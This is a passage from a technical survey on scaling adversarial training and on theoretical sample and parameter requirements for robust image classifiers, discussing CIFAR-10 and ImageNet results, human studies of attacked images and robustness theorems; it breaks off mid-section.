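An attacker who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount, is much harder to resist. Training with a small ℓ∞ budget never includes a pixel changed from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested two adversarially trained ResNet-50s on 500 ImageNet photographs with an attack that could change 50 pixels, about 0.1% of a 224×224 image. The attack cut their accuracy to 7.4% and 7.8%. Sparse-RS, an older attack of the same kind, had cut it to 11.0% and 10.8%.

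*A Guide to Robust Generalization* gives a more favourable picture for broader perturbations. Its models were trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, but its tests included an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The best models kept more than 80% accuracy on every type of test, both on the general object photographs of Caltech101 and on the satellite images. Models that did well on one type also tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. The correlation was 0.85 among the large encoders and 0.61 among the small ones, so a good ℓ∞ score predicts performance on other perturbations less reliably when the encoder is small.

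## How robustness grows with the scale of adversarial training

Generated images and larger networks raised the robust accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from about 54% to over 70%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how much further increasing both could raise it. They trained networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and fitted a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. It predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that getting close to this limit would take far more computation than is feasible. On ImageNet, by contrast, adversarial training on photographs from the web has brought large gains, with no sign yet of a limit.

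### The training runs

Bartoldson and colleagues used eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters. They followed the recipe of Wang and colleagues, with a budget of 8/255, but varied the number of generated images from 5 million to 100 million. The networks saw almost every image only once, so longer training meant new images. The study's 238 training runs took more than 10²² floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications in a computation.

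They also varied the quality of the images, because Wang and colleagues had found that a better generator produces a more robust classifier. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, one passes a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through an Inception network and records the activations of a late layer. If the real images' activations have mean μᵣ and covariance Σᵣ, and the generated images' have μ_g and Σ_g, then

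FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½ ),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The FID is zero when the means and covariances match, and it grows as the two sets diverge. It compares the sets as a whole, so it does not show whether a particular picture labelled "horse" looks like a horse.

A diffusion model produces worse images when it takes fewer denoising steps. For the generator that Wang and colleagues had used, FID fell from 35.54 with five steps to 14.26 with six, 6.79 with seven, 2.48 with ten and 1.82 with twenty. Two newer generators reached 1.76 and 1.65.

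Bartoldson and colleagues measured robustness by attacking the CIFAR-10 test images with 40 steps of PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss. They recorded each network's accuracy and TRADES loss. The accuracies tend to be about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack, which would have taken much longer to run.

### A formula for the loss

The main fit has the form

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A/N^α is the loss caused by the network's limited size, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. B′/D^β does the same for the limited number of images. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images of the same quality.

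The primes mark the two quantities that depend on image quality:

B′ = B · (1 + FID)^ζ  and  E′ = E · (1 + FID)^ε.

The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Because ε is positive, worse images raise the loss that no amount of scale can remove. Because ζ is negative, adding more images lowers the loss by less when the images are worse. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted these constants to runs with four of the seven image sources, and the formula accurately predicted the losses for two others. It did not fit the losses for the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54.

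For a network with 366 million parameters and 500 million images of the best available quality, the size term is about 0.06, the data term about 0.08 and the remaining loss about 0.56. Scale can therefore remove only 0.14 of a total loss of 0.70. A straight line fitted to the runs converts loss into accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

By this conversion, the network should be about 74% accurate under PGD, and infinite scale with the same images would add only ten percentage points. The accuracy limit at infinite scale depends strongly on image quality. With the constants above, it is about 70% for an FID of 14.26, 76% for 6.79, 84% for 1.65 and 90% for images that match the real ones perfectly.

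### Dividing compute between size and data

With a fixed amount of compute, a larger network has to train on fewer images. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the operations needed for one adversarial training step with ten PGD steps and TRADES. It came to about as much computation as 27 forward passes through the network, compared with three for an ordinary training step. Over all their runs, the total was within 1% of

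FLOPs = 7,822 · N · D.

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is 6ND. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine in the difference. The remaining factor of about 145 arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image.

Suppose that N rises by 1%. To keep the compute constant, D must fall by about 1%. This lowers the size term by α per cent and raises the data term by β per cent. The best division is the one at which these two changes cancel, so that

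α · A/N^α = β · B′/D^β.

Combining this condition with the formula for FLOPs gives the compute-optimal size and number of images:

N ∝ FLOPs^(β/(α+β))  and  D ∝ FLOPs^(α/(α+β)).

The reported exponents are 0.48 for N and 0.52 for D. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore have 10^0.48 ≈ 3.0 times the parameters and train on 10^0.52 ≈ 3.3 times the images. This is close to the rule for language models, which is to scale both equally. Poor images shift the balance towards parameters: in a simpler fit to the runs with an FID of 35.54, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, so ten times the compute would mean 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the images.

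By this rule, Wang and colleagues' record network, with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for its number of training images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with only 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59% under AutoAttack. They then used about seven times as much compute to train a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters on 500 million images, some of them repeated. It reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy, and MeanSparse later modified it to take the top place on RobustBench. Another network, trained entirely on generated images, reached 71.7%, so a classifier evidently doesn't need to train on real photographs if the image generator already has.

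Developers may still prefer a network smaller than the compute-optimal one because it is cheaper to run. Halving the network's size and training on more images to compensate would take only about 10% more compute.

### The predicted ceiling

The step from 71.59% to 73.71% is a gain of about 2.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the formula predicts smaller gains from further increases. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect images. That much computation would take 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors available in 2024 about 3,000 years. Under the compute-optimal rule, the network would have a few trillion parameters and train on tens of trillions of images, each 32 pixels wide.

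This forecast extrapolates far beyond the data. By the formula for FLOPs, training the smallest network on the smallest dataset in the main series of runs took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and training the largest on the largest took about 2.5 × 10²⁰, a range of three orders of magnitude. The estimate of 10³⁰ is more than nine and a half orders of magnitude above the largest of these runs and almost nine above the record model. It also assumes an FID of zero, but the best generator reached 1.65.

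Other reasonable formulas give different results. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complex formula that covers all seven image sources. Its remaining loss at an FID of zero is 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would correspond to an accuracy ceiling of about 87% under the conversion above. Their simplest method assumes no ceiling. It fits a power law to the lowest loss reached at each level of compute and extrapolates it. For the images with an FID of 1.76, this method predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ FLOPs, or roughly 88% accuracy. For the same images and compute, the main formula predicts a loss of 0.61, or roughly 80% accuracy, with a minimum possible loss of 0.56.

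The runs do not establish that a ceiling exists, because the main formula includes one through the constant E′ and the data determine only its height. The near-term forecast is much safer, since the networks trained at the recommended sizes performed as well as predicted or better, and all three methods indicate that earlier work had used too few images for the size of its networks.

### Images that people also get wrong

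Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that robust classifiers would stop at 90% accuracy because some attacked images no longer show what their label says. They showed three people the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. For each image, each person chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered version. GPT-4, a multimodal model from OpenAI, also classified the attacked images.

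The three people labelled 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Assuming the people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the 90% ceiling from the main formula.

An attacked image counted as valid if two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 counted as invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class. One horse, for example, had acquired the features of a dog. Most of the rest showed no clear object. Some perturbations of 8/255 therefore change what a person sees in such a small picture, rather than only exploiting a network's quirks.

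The 90.46% figure is much less certain than its two decimal places suggest. All three judges belonged to the research team, were familiar with CIFAR-10 and knew what the study was about. Three people are also too few to represent human vision in general. Nobody tested them on the other 7,371 images. Each 1% of errors on those images would lower the average by 0.74 points, so a 3% error rate would bring it down to about 88%.

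The attack did not cause all the human errors either. The model had already misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 photographs before they were altered, so the selection includes many that are hard to recognise. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the unaltered ones, which implies that they also got at least 11% of the unaltered ones wrong. Those 300 or so images account for three of the nine and a half points by which people fell short of a perfect score.

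However, the attack targeted the network. An attacker who could compute perturbations against a person might find more confusing images within the same perturbation limit, so the test does not measure human robust accuracy in the sense used for classifiers. The human score may well match the predicted ceiling by coincidence, since both figures could change considerably.

Invalid images explain only a minority of the model's failures, since 1,902 of the 2,629 images that fooled it were valid. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images from the test set, the model's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human average rose to 96.46%, so the gap stayed at about 17 points. Even 79.49% may be too high, because it assumes that the model would have withstood every valid perturbation of the removed photographs. AutoAttack searches for any image that fools the network,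 whether or not a person can still recognise it.

Earlier experiments, which Bartoldson and colleagues review, showed that some adversarial examples affect people. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues attacked ordinary convolutional networks and found that the resulting images reduced human accuracy when people saw them only briefly, though people generally answered correctly with enough time. Gaziv and colleagues reported in 2023 that small ℓ2 perturbations of ImageNet photographs could also mislead people, and more easily when the attacked network had undergone adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues' judges had no time limit, which fits the 2023 result.

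If attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people, the share of invalid images depends on the network under attack, not only on CIFAR-10, and could grow as networks improve. The human limit, which is 90% for this model, may therefore be lower for a future one.

Robust networks do not necessarily categorize images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested this by using an image generator and a search algorithm to produce pictures that one robust ImageNet classifier confidently labelled, say, a lion and another a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgments for each of 1,008 images.

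The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Each classifier, tested on the images made to target it, matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The way the images were made did not guarantee such low scores, since a model scored at least 85.5% in a simulation where human choices followed its probabilities.

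Seventeen other robust classifiers, not used to make the images, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these classifiers, those with higher accuracy under PGD did not tend to agree with people more often.

The two human studies examine different images, so their results can both be right. Bartoldson and colleagues studied images within a small distance of real photographs, where adversarial training directly shapes the network's classifications. The generated pictures in the other study had no such limit. A robust network can share some human confusions close to a photograph and still have very different boundaries between classes elsewhere.

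### Little return from compute alone

A smaller study gives an even less hopeful picture of scale. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 models. They varied the size of the WideResNet, the loss, the activation function, the number of PGD steps, the length of training and whether the model also saw a million generated images. They divided the range of compute into 19 bins, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted

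accuracy = C · FLOPs^0.01.

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01 ≈ 1.023, which would raise a model from 60% to about 61.4%. The curve explains 76% of the variation in the best accuracies, over a range of two orders of magnitude. Carbon emissions rise almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

The best of the 320 models had a robust accuracy of only 60.14%, well below the records of the time. Debenedetti and colleagues had tried to reproduce a published recipe that had reached 63.58%, but their version reached only 59.92%. They checked the code and settings carefully and never found the cause. They suggest that the best methods may depend on small details of the training setup. Because of this unexplained gap, their curve may describe their own implementation better than adversarial training in general.

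Generated images made a large difference in their experiments. The choice of loss and the use of weight averaging mattered a great deal without generated images, but adding them made those choices matter less and network size matter more. However, the experiments never used more than a million generated images, so much of the additional compute went into larger networks, stronger attacks and more passes over the same images.

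Bartoldson and colleagues' formula explains why enlarging the network alone would bring so little. With the dataset held at a million of the best generator's images, the data term stays at about 0.3, which limits accuracy to roughly 60% for a network of any size. The exact figure is unreliable because the fit used no dataset below 5 million images. Wang and colleagues passed 63% with a million images by showing them to the network many times.

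### Training on photographs from the web

ImageNet offers a different test because the web can supply enormous numbers of real photographs. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a method for adversarially training vision transformers on up to a billion images. Most web images have a caption but no class label, so AdvXL trains the image encoder to match each attacked image with its caption. A text encoder from a pretrained CLIP-style model, kept fixed during training, represents the captions.

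Attacking full-size images with several PGD steps would have been too expensive, so AdvXL works in two stages.

1. During a long pre-training stage, the model sees shrunken images, for example 112 pixels wide instead of 224, and the attack takes only one or two steps.
2. During a much shorter fine-tuning stage, the model sees full-size images, and the attack takes three steps.

In a test on ordinary ImageNet data, pre-training at 112 pixels used a quarter of the compute and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. One attack step during pre-training worked as well as three. Without fine-tuning, accuracy was only 39.3%. One-step training can fail completely on its own, but the stronger attacks used in fine-tuning evidently make up for its weakness here.

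The largest model has about a billion parameters. It was trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images, and processed 5.12 billion shrunken images in the first stage. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 71.0%, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier model, and its clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 78.9%. It used about twelve times as much compute as that earlier model. Its robust accuracy is also almost nine points above the best ImageNet score on RobustBench in July 2026, though the leaderboard evidently did not include this model.

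Robustness also improved against perturbations the model had not trained on. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, robust accuracy was 70.4%, up from a previous best of 56.2% for models trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. With an ℓ1 budget of 75, it rose from 33.8% to 46.7%.

A series of smaller runs shows where the gains came from. Accuracy is measured under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255, and compute is relative to the first row. The models increase in size from ViT-B to ViT-L to ViT-H. ImageNet-21K is the full collection of about 13 million images from which the usual 1,000-class set is drawn, and LAION-400M is another web collection.

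| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Images seen in pre-training | Compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | none | 256 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
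| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With only the 1.28 million standard ImageNet images, replacing the ViT-L with a ViT-H more than tripled the compute and raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points. Training the ViT-L on more varied images raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points with no extra compute. With the larger ImageNet-21K dataset, the ViT-H was 2.2 points ahead of the ViT-L. Wang, Li and colleagues did not see robust accuracy level off in their largest runs.

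*Double Visual Defense* (2025) later extended this approach by adversarially training the image encoder of a CLIP model on DataComp-1B. Training had three stages, with images of 112, 224 and 336 pixels and attacks of two, three and four steps. The text encoder, trained beforehand on unaltered data, stayed fixed. Connecting the image encoder to a language model and continuing adversarial training then produced Δ²LLaVA, which appears to be the assistant called Delta2 in McDonald and colleagues' experiments.

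The other direction replaces web photographs with generated ones. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reported 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, slightly above AdvXL's best figure. They found that the loss could start to oscillate during training and the network then overfitted to the attacks, so they had to change the training method as well as add images. Their result suggests large gains on ImageNet do not require a billion real photographs.

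### Why the gains differ so much

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they scaled different things. The table compares their gains in robust accuracy per tenfold increase in compute.

| Study | What grew | Accuracy range | Points per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | mainly network, attack steps and training length | near 60% | about 1.4 |
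| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | network and number of generated images | 71.59% → 73.71% | about 2.5 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, ImageNet | network only (ViT-L to ViT-H) | 54.7% → 54.9% | about 0.4 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, ImageNet | network, images and training length | 52.5% → 68.2% | about 8 |

The figures come from different attacks and budgets, so only the large differences are meaningful. On both datasets, more compute improves robustness very little if the number of training images stays the same. It helps much more when the number of images grows along with the network, and on ImageNet that number grew a thousandfold.

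The standard ImageNet training set also has far fewer pictures per class, about 1,300, while the CIFAR-10 networks in Bartoldson and colleagues' study had at least half a million, nearly all of them generated. If a law of the same form holds for ImageNet, the loss due to limited data was still large at the start of AdvXL's runs and fell quickly, whereas most of the remaining loss on CIFAR-10 was already the part that scale cannot remove. Robustness on ImageNet could then level off later in the same way. AdvXL's runs cannot show whether a ceiling exists or how high it is, because they cover only two orders of magnitude of compute and seldom change one factor at a time.

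New photographs may also be more useful than generated ones. The CIFAR-10 generator learned from 50,000 pictures, and its images can only recombine what those pictures contain, however many it produces. A billion web photographs include objects, poses and backgrounds that no ImageNet picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula accounts for this difference through FID, but a low FID does not guarantee variety beyond the original data.

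Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, found that large sets of generated images contain pictures much more similar to the test images than those in the original training set. The test images with the closest matches benefited most, and training on the most similar 1% could give about the same robustness as training on the whole generated set. They argue that the benchmark scores may therefore overstate how well these models generalise.

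That experiment needed the test images to choose the 1%, so it does not offer a more efficient way to train. It suggests that generated images help partly because some of them happen to be close to the test images. This is legitimate if the generator has never seen the test set, and any classifier does better on pictures that resemble its training data. But a robust model might gain less on photographs from another source that the generated images do not closely match.

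Robustness also depends on the choice of network, and the CIFAR-10 law covers only WideResNets. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers on Wang and colleagues' 50 million generated images in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their larger model reached 72.17% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000, with 95.76% clean accuracy. The longer run beat Bartoldson and colleagues' record by more than a point without a better image generator. Training five times as long improved robust accuracy at a rate of about four points per tenfold increase in compute, more than the WideResNets gained at a similar level.

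Transformers depend even more on generated images. In a shorter test under PGD, a smaller transformer had 56.85% robust accuracy when trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, 73.77% when 90% of the images were generated, and 73.56% when all of them were. A different architecture could therefore have a different limit, or approach the same one with less compute. But 75% is well below the limit of about 84% that the formula gives for WideResNets trained on the best generated images, so these results do not contradict it.

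It is also unclear whether invalid images limit ImageNet scores as they do on CIFAR-10. The usual ImageNet budget is half as large, and its photographs are far more detailed, so a perturbation of 4/255 may rarely change what a person sees. Gaziv and colleagues showed that perturbations can mislead people at this resolution, but they used ℓ2 perturbations. Bartoldson and colleagues leave the question open for other benchmarks. Researchers could get a first estimate by showing people the ImageNet photographs that AdvXL misclassifies under AutoAttack. Ideally, the judges would come from outside the research team and would also see images that the model classified correctly.

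## How much data and model size robust learning needs in theory

In the experiments with adversarial training, accuracy under attack rose mainly when the number of images grew. Several theorems suggest why a robust classifier may need far more examples or parameters than one that is only accurate. They concern what it takes to find a robust classifier, not whether one exists. Human vision shows that robustness is possible, since people recognise most photographs correctly and small perturbations seldom mislead them. But it does not show that a network can learn the same skill from 50,000 pictures.

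### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a simple task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An input is

x = yμ + σg,

where μ is an unknown vector of d numbers with length √d, g is standard Gaussian noise and σ is at most a small constant times d^¼. The learner needs only one labelled example (x₁, y₁) to classify new inputs with 99% accuracy. It takes w = y₁x₁ as its estimate of μ and predicts the sign of w·x.

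Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of μ is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. Each weight in w is 1 or −1 plus noise five times as large, and 42% of the weights have the wrong sign. The classifier still works because these errors are random and mostly cancel. For a new input of class +1, the score w·x averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it is almost never negative.

An attacker who may change each value by up to 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 · Σᵢ|wᵢ|, or about 10,170. This is more than the average score, so accuracy falls to about 47%. The errors in w no longer cancel, because the attacker follows the sign of each wᵢ, even where that sign is wrong. A robust classifier exists, but one example is not enough to find it. A classifier that used μ as its weights would have an average score of 10,000 with a standard deviation of only 500, and the same attack would lower the score by 2,500.

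Averaging yᵢxᵢ over n examples reduces the noise in each weight by a factor of √n. With d = 100 million and σ = 50, one example still gives nearly perfect clean accuracy, but reaching 50% robust accuracy requires averaging about 100. The dimension has grown by a factor of 10,000, and the number of examples needed has grown by the square root of that, a factor of 100.

The exact results bound this number from both sides. For an ℓ∞ budget ε between ¼d^(−¼) and ¼, and σ no larger than d^¼/32, Schmidt and colleagues proved that 64ε²√d examples suffice for 99% robust accuracy with high probability. Below that range of budgets, one example is enough. In the other direction, they drew μ at random, set σ to a constant times d^¼ and showed that any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d) if

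n ≤ c · ε²√d / log d,

for some constant c. That is hardly better than guessing. The required number thus grows as √d, apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

The proof of the lower bound uses a single perturbation. After n examples, the best estimate of μ is

m = n/(σ² + n) · z̄,

where z̄ is the average of yᵢxᵢ. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs of class +1 scatter around m and those of class −1 around −m, with the same spread. The attacker subtracts m from the former and adds it to the latter. Both classes now scatter around zero, and no classifier can tell them apart.

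This is within the budget if no entry of m exceeds ε. When n is small, a typical entry is about √n/σ, and the largest of d entries is roughly √(2 log d) times as large. The attack therefore works while n is below about ε²σ²/(2 log d). Since σ² is proportional to √d, this gives the bound.

The gap depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed inputs whose entries are all 1 or −1, like black and white pixels. A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change the sign of any entry, so a classifier can undo the attack by first rounding each entry to 1 or −1. One training example is then enough for robustness too. Linear classifiers, which cannot round, still need many more. In experiments, a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN,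 a set of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy.

Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why the bound for two spherical Gaussian distributions may not hold for photographs. First, the noise in photographs may be much smaller than d^¼. Second, the bound applies to algorithms that must work for most values of μ, while a network may start with useful assumptions about images, as convolutional networks do. People bring a great deal of visual experience to a new class of objects.

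### A task that needs exponentially many examples

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a task with a much larger gap. Each input has d values. The first d − 1 are each 1 or −1 at random, and a fixed rule φ assigns a label to every combination of them. The last value is a tiny number h if the label is +1, and −h if it is −1.

Clean inputs are easy to classify, because the sign of the last value always gives the label. A robust classifier also exists, which rounds the first d − 1 values to 1 or −1 and then applies φ, so no perturbation smaller than 1 changes its answer. But the learner does not know φ. If an attacker erases the last value with a change of size h, the learner has to guess the label unless it has seen the same combination of the other values in the training data.

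For any number of training examples n, Prach and Lampert use inputs with d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 values. For 50,000 examples, d is only 23. The first 22 values have about 4.2 million combinations, of which the training set contains at most 1.2%. No learner's robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules φ, can exceed 50.6%. Each additional input value doubles the number of examples required.

They also proved that exponentially many examples are always enough if the input values lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size r. The learner gives each input the label of its nearest training example, and the proof uses a covering argument.

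1. Two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, since otherwise some point would lie within r of both and would need two labels.
2. Divide the cube of possible inputs into ⌈1/r⌉ᵈ boxes with sides no longer than r. If a test input shares a box with a training example, the two are within r of each other and have the same label.
3. An attacker moves the test input by less than r/2. That training example is now less than 3r/2 away, and every example of another class is more than 3r/2 away, so the answer does not change.
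4. With 37⌈1/r⌉ᵈ training examples, the chance that a test input falls in a box with no training example is below 1%.

To guarantee robustness at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in this way, r would be 16/255, and the formula gives more than 10³⁷⁰⁰ images.

Real photographs violate the assumptions behind both numbers. They occupy a tiny part of the cube, so nearly all the boxes would be empty. Most rules φ have no pattern, whereas two pictures of a horse have much in common even if their pixels differ. People can recognise a horse without having seen a nearly identical photograph. Prach and Lampert estimated that CIFAR-10 effectively has about 28 dimensions, based on the distances between neighbouring images. Even with so few dimensions, a nearest-neighbour classifier would need at least 10³¹ images to have one within an ℓ2 distance of about 1 of a typical test image, so any practical robust classifier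 must generalise better than that.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robustness requires no more examples than ordinary accuracy, up to a constant factor. This is consistent with the gaps above because of the theorem's setting, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which the class of candidate classifiers is fixed and the number of examples must suffice for every possible distribution of data. In that worst case, even ordinary accuracy needs many examples. Linear classifiers need on the order of d, more than the √d of the Gaussian task, and a class containing every rule φ needs exponentially many. The gaps arise because ordinary accuracy needs unusually few examples on those particular data, where random errors cancel or a small value reveals the label.

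Requiring slightly less than full robustness can also reduce the data needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a case in which learning to withstand all but an arbitrarily small share of perturbations takes as few examples as ordinary learning. This helps little against an attacker, who searches for the perturbations that still work.

### Experiments with 1-Lipschitz networks

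Prach and Lampert tested whether real data behave like their construction by training 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs never change by more than the ℓ2 length of the change in the input. This makes it possible to prove that no change within the ℓ2 budget, here 36/255 (about 0.14), alters an answer, so they measured certified robust accuracy instead of relying on attacks.

They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and gave smaller subsets proportionally more epochs to keep compute equal. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy. Increasing compute alone helped much less, and its effect levelled off. With all 50,000 images, a convolutional network reached 62% on the test set and 93% on the training set, so it had enough capacity to fit the data robustly but did not generalise.

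Prach and Lampert then used up to a million of the generated images from Wang and colleagues. Accuracy kept rising at first, but the gains eventually faded when the network stayed the same size. A better-tuned 1-Lipschitz model from other researchers, also trained with a million generated images, reached 78.1%. The model therefore probably has to grow with the data, but Prach and Lampert did not vary its size separately, and they note that the lower quality of generated images may partly explain why the gains faded.

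CIFAR-10 also contains something like the tiny but informative last value. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 components left only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network still classified 85% of the test images correctly. When they added back the 16 largest components, an ordinary network reached 86% and a 1-Lipschitz network only 35%. The small components are more concrete evidence of fragile features than the formal definition that Nakkiran called vacuous. However, this dataset is artificial because it lacks the middle components, which would give the 1-Lipschitz network much more to learn from.

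### The universal law of robustness

Another theorem concerns the number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure the smoothness of a function f by its Lipschitz constant, the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖₂ over all pairs of inputs. They proved that if a function with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, then with high probability

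Lip(f) ≥ C · √(nd/p),

where C depends on the noise and on how closely the function fits, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Fitting n examples at all generally takes about n parameters, and the Lipschitz constant is then at least of order √d. To keep it constant as d grows, p must be of order nd. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

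- The parameters have a limited size, and small changes to them change the function only slightly. Without a limit, a single enormously precise number could encode almost any function.
- The labels contain noise that no function of the image can predict.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

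The proof begins with one fixed function and random labels of 1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot often be near both values, so for at least one of them, the probability that the function is near it on a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that the function fits all n labels is then about exp(−nd/L²). The chance that a class of N functions contains one that fits is at most N times this, so log N must be at least about nd/L² for a fit to be likely. A network with p parameters behaves roughly like a class with log N ≈ p, which gives p ≥ nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law L ≥ √(nd/p).

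About nd parameters are also enough to fit the training set smoothly. A function can store the d values and the label of each of the n examples, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and place a smooth bump around each example with a height that matches its label. Such a function would be useless on new images, so the law is about fitting the training set smoothly, not about robust accuracy on a test set.

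Bubeck and Sellke estimate how many parameters a robust ImageNet model needs, though they call the estimate highly speculative. ImageNet has 1.4 × 10⁷ images of 2 × 10⁵ values each, so nd is about 3 × 10¹². They guess that the effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than the number of values, which gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The robust networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. The result depends almost entirely on that guess. One published estimate puts ImageNet's dimension at about 40, in which case a model would need only about 6 × 10⁸ parameters. Bubeck and Sellke caution that data confined to a small region can behave as if they had more dimensions than such estimates suggest.

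The law depends on dimension because it assumes isoperimetry, which nobody has established for photographs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops this assumption and shows that, for arbitrary data in a bounded region, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/p), so about n parameters might be enough for a smooth fit. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) assumes a weaker form of concentration and recovers the full √(nd/p) bound as long as p is not much larger than n. For larger networks the bound weakens to about n√d/p, so a smooth fit would need n√d parameters, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10. Peter also cites random-feature models, which stay non-robust however large they are, so having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness.

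The condition about fitting noise matters even more in practice. The record network from Bartoldson and colleagues had about 4,000 times fewer parameters than nd for its 500 million training images. This is consistent with the law, because a network that sees most images only once or a few times is unlikely to fit the noise in their labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early could avoid the requirement. People can also recognise objects without memorising the label of every picture they have seen.

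### When more training examples hurt

These results treat training examples as interchangeable, but some examples may reduce robustness. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed this in a linear model trained adversarially on m normal examples and n hard ones. Normal examples have one strong feature and many weak ones, as in Tsipras and colleagues' task. Hard examples have the weak features and a "memorisation feature", which is strong in the training data but weak in new data.

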